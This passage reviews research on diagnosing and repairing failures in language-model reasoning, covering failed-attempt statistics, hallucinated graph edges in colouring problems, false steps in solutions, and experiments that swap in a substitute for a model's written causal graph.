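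Many attempts at the same problem can be more informative than one explanation. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) used statistics of failed attempts to choose which intervention to try, without reading the attempts' text. This raised the rescue rate by 12.2 percent on problems that another attempt could not solve but a different intervention could. The method does not need access to the model's weights. It suggests what may repair a failure, but does not show what happened inside the model.

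Written reasoning can still suggest why a model failed. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, asked reasoning models to colour eight-node graphs with four colours. Most errors were claims that a colourable graph had no valid colouring, and many explanations mentioned edges not in the prompt. For one wording of the problem, 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 errors of this type included invented edges that would have made its answer right, compared with 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini Beta at low reasoning effort.

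Heyman and Zylberberg call such cases evidence "though not proof" that the invented edges caused the errors. The model may have written an explanation that didn't reflect how it reached the answer, and an extra edge can make a dense graph uncolourable by coincidence. They therefore designed further problems to test whether the invented edges cause errors, using only the models' final answers. The models most often invented edges between the highest-numbered nodes, such as 6 and 7. If those edges cause the errors, a model should fail more often on graphs that an edge between 6 and 7 would make uncolourable than on similar graphs where it would make no difference.

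Reasoning text may also contain no identifiable mistake. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) located a false equation in only 32.9 percent of failed solutions, and in about half of those the first step was already false. At most 16 percent of the failures therefore had a correct beginning that a repair could keep. Retrying with a diagnosis solved 18.5 percent of 1,068 failed problems, while retrying without one solved 15.1 percent.

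A map that the model writes has similar limits. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a written reasoning graph as an output, distinct from the model's hidden process. A model could copy a correct map from the prompt without using it to choose a route, or write a wrong map even though its hidden states encode the right one.

Changing the graph a model has written down gives much better evidence of whether the model uses it than reading the graph alone. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) had models write down a graph of causes and effects in a fixed format and then answer a question from it. They then hid the original problem from Qwen3.5-27B and replaced the graph with another valid one that reversed the correct answer. The model switched to the new answer in 90 percent of cases. This shows that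 the model can use a written graph when it has no other source, but it might rely on the graph less when it can also see the original problem.

Replacing the model's own graphs with correct ones removed most of the remaining errors, so the main difficulty was building the graph. In a separate task about family relationships, accuracy stayed low even with correct graphs because the model struggled to combine the relationships. This substitution requires only text. In the six-node example, a researcher could delete C–E from the model's written map, hide the original edge list and check whether the route from A to F changes to A–B–D–E–F.

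Any remedy also has to be tested on problems the model already solved. Across three runs, the method of Sun and colleagues corrected 141 of the baseline's errors but introduced 62 new ones. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents and also reports that one recovery method rescued 27.1 percent of the failures on a question-answering benchmark but only 2 of 149 on spreadsheet tasks. The question-answering failures made up 85 percent of the total, so a single average would have hidden how rarely the method worked on spreadsheets.
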